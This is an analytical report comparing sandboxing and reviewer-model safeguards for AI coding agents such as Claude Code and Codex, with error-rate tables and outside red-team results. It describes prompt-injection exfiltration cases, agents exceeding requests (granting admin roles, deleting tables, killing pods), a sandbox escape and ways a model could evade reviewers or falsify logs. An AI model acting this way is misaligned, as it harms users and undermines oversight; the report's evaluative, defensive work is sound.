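The user's expertise therefore determines whether approval can be part of the safeguard, but it doesn't explain as well why developers get the weaker boundary. A developer can benefit from a virtual machine as much as an accountant can, and in Claude Code's early weeks, people who understood the approval prompts still stopped reading them. Developers probably get the weaker boundary because a virtual machine would require extra setup. Their compilers, databases and logins are already on their own machine, and the virtual machine would need its own copies or a way to reach them.

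Cowork still relies partly on its users. Someone who shares a folder containing ten years of documents gives the agent access to all of them. Anthropic offers read-only folder access and access that allows changes but not deletion, either of which would suit that person well.

Anthropic has also moved Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine, and only the code the agent executes now runs inside. When the whole agent ran inside, Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Connectors installed on the computer also run outside, so users and administrators have to decide whether to trust them, as they would with any other program.

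### Fewer prompts and blocked attacks

In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in its internal use of Claude Code. It didn't say how many users or sessions were included or how it made the comparison.

Part of the reduction follows from the design, because in auto-allow mode, shell commands that stay within the sandbox's limits run without a prompt. At Anthropic's rate, a developer who used to see 100 prompts a day would see 16. Presumably most of the other 84 concerned commands that the sandbox could contain. This is good evidence that the sandbox's limits leave room for ordinary work, because tighter ones would have produced constant requests to cross them. But the figure doesn't measure harm, and nobody has reported whether developers read the remaining 16 prompts any more carefully.

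The phishing exercise of February 2026 comes closer to testing the main argument. Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The message to the employee looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, and the attached prompt read like routine setup instructions. Anthropic's model-based defences look for actions that depart from what the user wants, and here there was no such departure to detect. Anthropic observes that a human contractor would have followed the same instructions.

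Anthropic's conclusion that only limits in the environment hold in such a case may be slightly too strong. A reviewer model with a rule against uploading credentials could block the upload no matter who asked for it, though it would have to recognise such an upload every time.

The sandbox's default settings might not have been enough. As documented in May 2026, they let commands read most of the disk, so the credentials would probably have been readable unless somebody had blocked access to the folder that held them. The proxy would have prompted the employee to approve an unfamiliar destination, but the employee already believed the task was legitimate. To protect against this, a company has to block access to the folder or use the managed setting that refuses unlisted sites without a prompt.

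The largest of the controlled tests in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* used 18 tasks with a planted attack and 12 ordinary tasks, and ran each twice with one locally hosted model. Without safeguards, 12 of the 36 attack runs caused harm. With a strict sandbox and no network, none did. But the sandbox also made 12 of the 24 ordinary runs fail, exactly those that needed the network.

The sandboxed setup also included some checks in the harness, so the sandbox alone may not explain the result of zero. A smaller experiment left those checks out and used a different sandbox, OpenShell. Attacks caused harm in 10 of 12 runs under a permissive policy and in none of 12 under a restrictive one. The researchers wrote the tasks themselves and the samples are small, but the direction of the results fits the argument, as does the disruption to ordinary work.

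### Upkeep, broken tools and lost visibility

An allowlist needs maintenance because every new service an agent uses requires another entry. McKerchar, who favours these limits, calls this a real operational burden across many agents, and says that companies have seen trial projects fail because they constrained the agent too much. He suggests logging traffic without blocking it at first, then writing the rules once normal use is clear. OpenAI also uses its logs after deployment to see how often the network limits block or prompt its staff and where those limits need adjusting.

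Some tools don't work in a sandbox. Docker is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests running Docker commands outside it, which leaves those commands without its protection. OpenAI also lets Codex run some harmless commands outside the sandbox without approval, such as those that only read details of a proposed code change. Scott Logic found sandboxing for agents much less mature on Windows than on macOS or Linux, and warned that moving a complex development setup into a container may not be feasible.

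Prasakis informally surveyed 33 people who used, or had used, a sandbox for a coding agent. They were mostly engineers recruited through the author's own contacts. Eight had trouble with networking, eight with having to set up their tools again, and seven with sharing files. Nine of the 26 current users had no significant difficulty. The complaints still matter for safety because people tend to switch off burdensome controls, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

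Better design can remove some of the trouble of using a sandbox. Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for macOS that connects the current folder automatically and makes the agent's test servers available on the user's computer. In 23 tests of built-in features, SideKernel and the commercial Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and three other products passed 12. Prasakis wrote both SideKernel and the tests, so the ranking is weak evidence. These conveniences could also let a malicious agent damage anything in the connected folder or offer a harmful service to the host.

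Isolation also hides the agent from a company's security software. Many companies install endpoint detection programs, which watch each computer for suspicious behaviour. When Anthropic offered Cowork to large customers, their security teams asked why these programs couldn't see inside the virtual machine that contained Claude. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

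OpenAI has a better reply for Codex, at least where companies collect the agent's own logs. These record user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network connections. Endpoint software might report only that a program opened an unusual connection, while the agent's log can show what the user asked for. OpenAI feeds the logs to a model that sorts alerts for its security team. The two kinds of record work best together, because an attacker who controlled the agent's software might also be able to falsify its log.

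Boundaries can fail outright. Prasakis cites the incident in which an OpenAI agent system broke out of its sandbox and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is a reason to use several layers of containment and to be cautious about relaxing supervision because of any single layer.

### Harm through permitted channels

A sandbox doesn't prevent misuse of the access it grants. An agent that needs a secret and an internet connection for its job can leak the secret over that connection. Useful agents also tend to regain access through other services. Scott Logic describes how a contained agent still needs to write to the source code server, the issue tracker and other remote systems, and so ends up with most of the developer's powers.

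Cowork had a leak of this kind. Its allowlist included Anthropic's own service, because the product can't run without it. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could cause Claude to upload other files from the folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the list. Anthropic said that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" and that the data was still exfiltrated.

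After the leak, Anthropic began to treat each entry on the allowlist as permission to use every function available at that address, rather than as a safe place. Anthropic's own service answers requests to the model, but it also stores files for any customer. Anthropic fixed the problem with a second proxy that accepts only requests tied to the user's own session. The general difficulty remains, because any sandboxed agent that uses a cloud model must be able to contact the model's provider. Many will also need a site such as GitHub, where strangers can have accounts too.

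In the incidents Anthropic describes, the proxy it had written itself failed, while the widely used parts of its systems did not. Anthropic advises other developers to prefer established isolation software to their own. This is sensible for the kernel-level parts, but an off-the-shelf product doesn't come configured for the specific functions of a service that a particular agent needs.

The largest experiment in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reproduced the problem by adding a helper program outside the sandbox to deliver requests to approved destinations. All 24 ordinary runs then succeeded, compared with 12 under the sandbox alone, but the number of attack runs that caused harm rose from 0 to 4 of 36. Checking the outgoing data for known secrets reduced this to 2. The paper concludes that approving a destination does not amount to approving the data sent there.

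They also tried specifying the permitted content. A rule that accepted only a few exact messages blocked both attack runs, but it rejected both legitimate uploads because the agent had formatted a line break differently. A more tolerant version accepted the legitimate uploads and still blocked the attacks. The test covered four runs with one fixed message, and a programmer can rarely write down in advance everything an agent may legitimately send.

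In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that no fixed policy for a whole system can handle harmful combinations of harmless tools. In their example, a developer asks an agent to copy a settings file from an old project into a new one, and later to publish the new project on GitHub. Each action is harmless alone, but if the settings file contains a secret key, together they publish the key. The researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku. A fixed sandbox either permits publishing and leaks the key, or blocks the network and prevents harmless publishing too.

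They propose setting the limits separately for each tool call. First, a program analyses the tool's source code and lists everything the tool could do, such as writing files or contacting the network. The tool's developer wraps each of these operations in a small sandbox, and the analysis verifies that none was missed. When the agent calls the tool, software on the user's side sends a policy for that call, and the sandboxes enforce it. In the GitHub example, the policy could hide the settings file from the publishing command, and the rest of the project would still be published.

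The researchers tested a prototype on three scenarios, each with a legitimate version and a harmful one. The first was the GitHub case. In the second, a file-writing tool secretly sent usage statistics over the network, and in the third, the agent could save a key in the wrong folder. The researchers recorded the agent's sessions once and replayed them under four arrangements.

| Protection | Legitimate versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
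|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with per-call sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox made the right decision in three of the six cases, which is no better than no protection. But Adam and colleagues chose scenarios that illustrate the weakness of fixed policies, so the result can't show how often such cases arise in practice. The prototype also works only for tools written in Rust, and many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, which are harder to analyse reliably.

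A bigger limitation of the comparison is that the researchers assumed a correct policy was available for each request, while the fixed sandbox had no such policies. Much of the advantage may come from those policies, which have to reflect what the user intends and whether a file contains anything sensitive. Adam and colleagues suggest that users could write them, which is laborious, or that a language model could generate them. A model that misread the request could then write a policy that permits the leak, and the sandboxes would enforce it.

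## The case for review by a second model

A sandbox applies the same limits to a command whether or not the user wanted it. If an agent can write to a customer database, the sandbox lets it correct one address or delete every record. The per-call policies that Adam and colleagues propose are more precise, but somebody still has to work out what the user's request covers. Supporters of model review want a second language model to do this by comparing risky actions with the request before they run.

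Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case of this kind from the company's own work. Someone wanted read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant a cloud role with full administrative control. Granting a read-only role would presumably mean contacting the same service with the same login, so a limit on network destinations would either allow both or block both. The reviewer model caught that the role exceeded the request.

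More detailed permission rules would help only a little. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions for Claude Code. An automated estimate was that Claude Code's built-in controls could cover 16.6 per cent of these rules, and a check against human labels suggested that the true share was lower. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns don't inspect.

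A person could apply a rule like that, but an agent may make hundreds of calls in a turn, and people tend to accept nearly every prompt. Trębacz and colleagues object to having the agent judge its own actions because developers optimise it to finish the task, which pushes it to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. A separate reviewer has a narrower job, and its developers can test and improve it separately from the agent. Trębacz and colleagues accept less predictability than a traditional security rule offers in exchange for a reviewer that can take account of circumstances.

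### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode settles many actions without the reviewer model. Anthropic's documentation of November 2026 gives the order:

1. The harness checks the user's stored rules. A matching rule can allow the call, deny it or send it to the user, apart from a few exceptions such as protected paths.
2. The harness approves read-only actions and ordinary edits to files in the working folder. Anthropic's reason for exempting the edits is that the user can review them later through version control.
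3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and most connector calls.

Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the test and edits a source file, neither of which goes to the reviewer. It then runs `npm test`, which the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Finally, it tries to delete a folder of old test data, and the reviewer has to decide because no rule covers that command.

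The review has up to two stages. In the first, the model is told to err towards blocking and answers only yes or no to whether the action should be blocked. If it answers no, the action goes ahead. If it answers yes, it receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so few have to wait for the slower reasoning. The second stage can also reuse almost all of the first stage's processing, because only the last instruction differs.

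Customers can change three parts of the reviewer's prompt, which set the trusted systems, the actions to block, and the exceptions. The rest is fixed, and it instructs the model to judge a command by its real effect and to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In March 2026, the default had more than twenty block rules. By November, the documentation listed more than forty kinds of blocked action, including merging a code change that no person has approved and disabling a test that guards a security feature. A user can clear many blocks by approving the specific action in conversation. Since August, however, the reviewer has been instructed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

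In the March design, the reviewer saw the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to persuade the reviewer, and the outputs because they may carry an attacker's instructions. In tests, adding explanations and outputs made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest such actions, but it also blocked things that the user had plainly requested.

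Hiding tool outputs prevents the reviewer from checking where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the ID came from a query or the agent made it up. Since March, Anthropic has added selected facts to the reviewer's input, including the CLAUDE.md file, whether a destructive command would discard uncommitted work, and whether a push goes to a public, private or trusted repository.

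Another safeguard is a probe that scans tool outputs, such as web pages, files and command results, for planted instructions before they enter the agent's prompt. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning but still lets the text through. To succeed, an attacker has to redirect the agent despite any warning, and the resulting action must then look acceptable to a reviewer that never read the attacker's text.

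An agent can also hand part of a job to another agent, called a subagent. The reviewer checks the delegated task before the subagent starts, because to the subagent an instruction from the parent agent looks like a request from the user. It then checks the subagent's actions under the usual rules, and finally its work and report. If this last check finds a problem, Claude Code delivers the report with a warning attached, but any damage the subagent did has already happened by then.

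### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. The company gave it a dedicated documentation page on 11 May, according to *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026). Codex asks for approval mostly at the sandbox boundary, so the reviewer judges only a small part of the agent's work.

In the earlier example of the failing test, the Codex agent can edit the source file, run the test and delete the old test data without review, provided it stays inside the project folder. If the test needs a library from the internet, the sandbox blocks the download. The agent then requests wider access for that command, and the request goes to the reviewer. OpenAI's documentation lists several other triggers for review, such as editing a file outside the permitted folders or visiting a new website with Codex's browser tool. Turning on Auto-review doesn't widen the sandbox, and it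 has no effect under the approval policy `never`.

The reviewer is itself a Codex agent. It receives the exact request and a condensed transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It doesn't get the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. OpenAI designed it to block actions that send private data to untrusted destinations, search for credentials, weaken security in a broad or lasting way, or destroy things with a serious risk of permanent loss.

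A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer along with the user's approval, but the reviewer can still block the action if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

In April, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting. OpenAI announced in *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes, that it would withdraw GPT-5.4 from Codex on 31 August for people who sign in with ChatGPT. The reviewer may therefore run on a newer model now, and the April test results may not apply to it.

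### Coverage, context and failure

The two designs differ in what they send to the reviewer and in what happens when review goes wrong. The Claude Code column is based on the November 2026 documentation, and the Codex column on the page OpenAI first published in May.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Most shell commands, web requests and connector calls | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and other calls that need approval |
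| Tool outputs | Hidden from the reviewer | Relevant ones included |
| Agent's explanations | Hidden from the reviewer | Visible updates included, hidden reasoning left out |
| Repeated denials | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, asks the user | After 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn, ends the turn |
| No verdict | Denies the action | Reports a timeout to the agent, separately from a denial |

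If the folder of old test data holds a week of uncommitted work, Claude Code's reviewer has a chance to stop the deletion, but Codex's reviewer does not, because the sandbox permits the deletion without review. However, Codex depends on its reviewer's judgement for far fewer commands. In both products, a command that the reviewer wrongly approves can do damage outside the project.

Codex's reviewer sees tool outputs, so it could check whether "abc123" came from a query, but it also reads whatever an attacker planted in them. Anthropic's test is evidence against including tool outputs, but it used Anthropic's own prompt and model, and a reviewer that can look things up for itself might gain more from them.

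The limits on repeated denials also catch different patterns. Codex ends the turn after ten denials within 50 consecutive reviews, while Claude Code pauses after 20 denials over the whole session. If the reviewer denies every fourth action, Codex ends the turn after 40 reviews and Claude Code pauses after 80. If the reviewer denies every sixth action, Codex never reaches its limit, but Claude Code pauses after 120 reviews. Codex therefore reacts faster to a burst of denials, and Claude Code to a slow accumulation. In March 2026, reaching either limit ended a scripted Claude Code run, but by November Anthropic let such runs continue.

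A reviewer can also fail to answer. Claude Code can now have the server review actions as part of the session's ordinary model requests. If the server takes on the review but returns no verdict for an action, the harness denies that action, and it can stop the turn after ten such responses in a row. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that applies written rules first and can send unclear cases to a model. If the model is unreachable, the system holds the action for further review. Codex tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. Presumably the action doesn't run until a review succeeds, but OpenAI's documentation is less explicit about this.

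### Error rates for auto mode

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026, when the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. Anthropic measured how often the reviewer stopped harmless actions (false blocks) on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. To measure how often it let dangerous actions through (misses), Anthropic used 52 real overeager actions, which staff had refused at the time or somebody had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 attempted data thefts that it generated for the test.

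| | False blocks, real calls | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage runs only on actions the filter has flagged, so it can only lift blocks. It lifted about 810 of the 850 false blocks. It also let through actions that the filter alone would have stopped: 39 data thefts and about five of the 52 overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

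Anthropic calls the 17 per cent "the honest number", but it rests on a small sample. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, this gives 0.196 ± 0.102, so the true miss rate on actions like these could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The same formula gives roughly 4 to 7 per cent for the data thefts.

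These intervals account only for sampling error. The 52 cases were ones that somebody had noticed, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that looked harmless enough for everyone to overlook, and a reviewer may well find those harder to catch. Anthropic invented the thefts, and real ones may not resemble them.

### What a block means when danger is rare

The number of misses also depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, a rate chosen only for illustration. With the March error rates, the reviewer wrongly blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions (0.4 per cent). It blocks about 8 of the dangerous ones and misses about 2. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of dangerous actions.

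| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | False blocks | Correct blocks | Misses | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 10 | 40 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 17% |
| 100 | 40 | 83 | 17 | 68% |

In the middle row, five out of six blocks are false, so a user who looks into one will usually find nothing wrong. That could teach people to overrule the reviewer without much thought. But the reviewer reduces the number of dangerous actions that run from ten to about two (between one and three, given the interval). A false block typically means one retry, while a miss could destroy a database, so accepting forty false blocks to stop eight dangerous actions may be a very good trade. The fast filter alone would catch one more dangerous action but produce about 800 more false blocks, which hardly anyone would put up with.

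False blocks also add up in long sessions. At a rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent that had done nothing wrong would be blocked twenty times in about 5,000 actions, enough to trigger Claude Code's session limit.

The same arithmetic weakens one of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic reports that the reviewer denied at least one action in about 10 per cent of sessions at the software company Gusto, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But if false blocks occur independently at the March rate, a session of 26 actions has a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one, so Gusto's figure could arise without any dangerous actions. To show that the reviewer is useful there, someone would have to check how many of the denials were correct.

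### OpenAI's evaluation of Auto-review

Trębacz and colleagues, who published OpenAI's results on 30 April 2026, illustrate them with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

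Codex's seven denials aren't comparable with the 48 blocks in the example for Claude Code, because Codex's sandbox dealt with most actions before review and the two companies' staff may do different work. OpenAI also doesn't say how many of the seven denials were correct. The reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests that OpenAI's own users had approved. If those users were right, it wrongly denies about 0.9 per cent of harmless requests, which would be six or seven in 720, so nearly all of the denials could have been false. But the users may have approved some requests they shouldn't have.

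To measure how often the reviewer misses dangerous actions, OpenAI used synthetic cases, because its internal traffic contains few such actions. The reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of the overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. For prompt injection, OpenAI reports a denial rate of 99.3 per cent when it counts only remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside addresses, and 90.2 per cent when it also counts destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed. If so, the lower figure partly reflects a disagreement over what counts as dangerous.

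On the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench, the reviewer denied at least one action in 96.1 per cent of the recorded sessions. This is easier than catching every dangerous action, because the denial might come after the damage or concern a different step. OpenAI gives no sample sizes for these tests, so nobody can calculate an interval like the one for Anthropic's 52 cases.

The figures also leave out actions that never reach the reviewer. An agent that deletes files inside the project makes no request, so the deletion doesn't count as a miss. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions could act unseen inside the sandbox or make a request that looks innocent. Their red-teaming, in which people and automated systems tried to defeat the reviewer, also found commands it wrongly approved.

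### Tests by outside firms

In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Apollo shared some of the successful ones, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against them, mainly by giving it more information about repositories, uncommitted work and data handling. Apollo then tested the reviewer on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

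The second set is the better evidence, because Anthropic couldn't adjust the reviewer to it. On that set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version missed 12 per cent of the attacks in this set too, the improved one missed just under 8 per cent (6 plus roughly 1.8). This suggests that most of the improvement carries over to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks there were, or whether the improved reviewer also blocked more harmless actions.

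Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from another firm, Trajectory Labs. It covered 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Trajectory did not share the scenarios with Anthropic. In real use, a successful attack could have led to data theft, financial fraud or stolen login details.

| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
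| The latest Claude models in bypass mode, on average | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex Full Access | 19.03% |

The zero is weak evidence for auto mode's reviewer, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without one. If the 0.09 per cent is an average over three models with 720 attempts each, it represents two successes in 2,160, which left auto mode almost no room to improve. Codex shows a much larger drop, from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent, but moving from Full Access to Auto-review also turns on the sandbox, so the reviewer may account for only part of the drop.

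Ten attempts at one scenario are also much less informative than one attempt at each of ten scenarios. If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent. If each scenario counts only once, the upper limit is about 4 per cent.

The test had several limitations. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory, so the test didn't cover the companies' own browser safeguards. The attackers developed their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the models under test. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran at least one step below theirs. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

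Claude Code has also changed a lot since then. Trajectory tested version 2.1.205, which was current on 17 July. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it had reached version 2.1.246 by 26 August and 2.1.322 by 12 November.

*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that on 26 August 2026, an outside researcher named Rehberger described attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode. One worked in three of five runs, and two variants worked in three of five and four of five. These samples are far too small to give a general success rate, but they show that the earlier result of zero in 720 doesn't mean auto mode is immune, especially against someone who designs an attack for it.

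### Independent tests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April without Anthropic's involvement. They wrote 128 requests for routine server work, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling jobs. The purpose of each request was clear, but the wording left open exactly what to change, how far the effects could spread or how risky the action was. Claude Code made 253 changes in response, and auto mode missed 81 per cent of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

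besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the underlying counts: 27 correct blocks, 115 misses, 22 false blocks and 89 correct approvals. Ji and colleagues report that 93 of the 253 changes (36.8 per cent) were project edits, which auto mode doesn't review. Combining the counts with the 70.3 per cent miss rate they give for reviewed actions shows where the misses came from. The reviewer considered and approved 64 unauthorised actions, and another 51 never reached it. Reviewing every edit would therefore have left more than half of the misses in place.

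Ji and colleagues point out that their 81 per cent miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they made their requests ambiguous on purpose. By their standard, more than half of the resulting changes were unauthorised, which is very unlike ordinary work. A Claude model labelled the actions, with human checks, and people could reasonably disagree about what a vague request permits. The high miss rate still matters to anyone who gives an agent loosely worded instructions about shared systems. Making the reviewer stricter wouldn't solve the problem, because it also wrongly blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless actions it reviewed.

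*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies another weakness. Its example is `make clean && make`, which is meant to delete old build files and rebuild the project. In one project, the instructions behind `make clean` delete only a build folder. In another, they delete the source code and its history. A reviewer that gets only the text of the command can't tell which of these will be deleted.

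They built a reviewer called Caper to fix this. Caper runs each command in an isolated container with no network, records what changed, and gives a short report to a reviewer model. If the model approves, the changes stay. If it refuses, Caper restores the container to its earlier state and tells the agent why. The researchers tested it on SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks that each contain a danger, and on 102 tasks where the harm was inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Each of the 102 had a harmless twin with the same request and command.

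| System | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, hidden harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | not applicable |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as auto mode's reviewer, so these aren't error rates for the product as Anthropic ships it. The run without approval also used a different harness, so the small difference in harm between it and auto mode can't be attributed to review alone. The comparison between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code is much cleaner, because both used the same agent, reviewer model and harness.

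One task shows where the improvement came from. The user asked the agent to migrate a database with `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Auto mode approved it because the user had requested that exact command. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and its reviewer rejected the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

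A stricter reviewer would not have made up for the lack of this evidence. When Wu and colleagues withheld the report from Caper's reviewer, it blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless twins. When they had the model predict the effects from the files instead, harm fell to 3.9 per cent, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8 per cent of the twins. Anthropic's use of `git status` applies the same idea to one kind of harm.

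The study also supports keeping the reviewer separate from the agent. Another system, YoloFS, shows the agent what its command changed and leaves it to undo any damage. With YoloFS, the harm rate on the 102 tasks was 35.3 per cent, over four times Caper's rate, and in 36 of the tasks the agent never undid anything. Timing may explain part of this, since YoloFS shows the changes only after the command has run.

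Caper also has limits. Rolling back a container can't recall an email or restore a record on a remote server, so Caper has to block such effects during the trial run. A tool might behave differently after the trial. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who knew about Caper. Caper also wouldn't solve the problem that Ji and colleagues found. A report can show that a command deletes six branches, but if the user only asked to "clean up old branches", somebody still has to find out which branches they meant.

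Neither study tested Codex. Wu and colleagues left it out because most of the harm in their tasks happens inside the project folder, where Codex's default sandbox lets commands run without review. A better reviewer would not prevent that harm, so Codex users need a backup or a recent commit to protect against it.

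## Should safeguards be on by default?

A sandbox or a reviewer model protects only the people who have it switched on, and most sessions start with the settings the agent's maker chose. OpenAI and Anthropic chose different defaults, and Anthropic changed its defaults during 2026. Hardly anyone wants agents to ship with no protection, but people disagree about which safeguards should be on from the start, who should bear the burden when one gets in the way, and whether a company may switch one on for customers who never asked for it.

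### The case for default-on

An opt-in safeguard helps only people who know it exists, see why they might need it and turn it on. A security engineer may do all three, but someone who has just installed a coding agent to fix a spreadsheet script probably won't. People who dislike a default-on safeguard can more easily change the setting, because they notice the safeguard when it interrupts them and can look for a way to turn it off.

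A hypothetical example shows how much the default can matter. Suppose a product has 1,000 users, of whom 900 would be better off with a safeguard and 100 without it, and only one in ten people with the wrong setting ever changes it. If the safeguard is off by default, 810 people stay on the wrong setting, compared with 90 if it is on by default. The result would reverse if most users were better off without the safeguard. The calculation also doesn't account for the fact that a missing safeguard can do far more harm than an unnecessary block.

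The people harmed may also have had no say in the settings. Anthropic describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of containers) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Presumably many of those jobs belonged to colleagues who had never seen that session's settings. Leaving the choice to users would be easier to defend if they could harm only themselves.

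Default safeguards are a small inconvenience to experts, who can easily change them. In Claude Code, a keyboard shortcut changes the permission mode for one session, and one line in a settings file changes it for all later sessions.

Security agencies made a similar case before coding agents were common. In 2023, a group including America's CISA and Britain's NCSC urged software makers to ship products that are secure without extra configuration or charges. The agencies wanted vendors to explain the risks of loosening a product's settings, instead of leaving customers to work out how to tighten them.

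Anthropic makes the most explicit argument for having a reviewer on by default. It reports that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. The comparison was with an average user, who approves nearly every prompt. The result therefore supports the default for average users, but it doesn't show whether someone who reads prompts carefully should accept it.

### The case for opt-in

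A company knows things about its own systems that a vendor can't. According to Anthropic, auto mode's reviewer initially trusts only the working directory and the remote repositories already configured for it, and treats everything else as external, including the company's own storage until someone lists it as trusted.

If a company gets the reviewer before anyone has written that list, the reviewer will block more legitimate actions by mistake. Even at the 0.4 per cent false-block rate that Anthropic measured in March, 500 developers whose agents each make 200 tool calls a day would see about 400 false blocks a day. Anthropic measured that rate among its own staff, and its engineers presumably knew how to describe their systems, so the rate could be higher at a company without the list.

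Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed three of Anthropic's customers for the company's blog, and all of them had adjusted something or made exceptions:

- At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen stopped the reviewer from approving messages to other people, because he doesn't want Claude acting for him in a conversation.
- Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes.
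- At Gusto, Chad Kunsman leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said.

Anthropic chose these customers because they like auto mode, so their reservations are more informative than their praise. Although none of them asked for the reviewer to be off by default, they all knew something about their work that the default couldn't account for.

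The reviewer also costs money, and some companies may pay for it without having requested it. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging individual and Team customers for the reviewer's extra model use, and said it planned to do the same for Enterprise and pay-as-you-go customers in the coming month. According to its documentation of 24 November, separate reviewer calls still count towards those customers' usage. Reviews on Anthropic's server require no separate calls, but a company's network proxy can strip out the server's results. Claude Code then makes separate calls instead, and displays a notice about the charge if the account pays for them.

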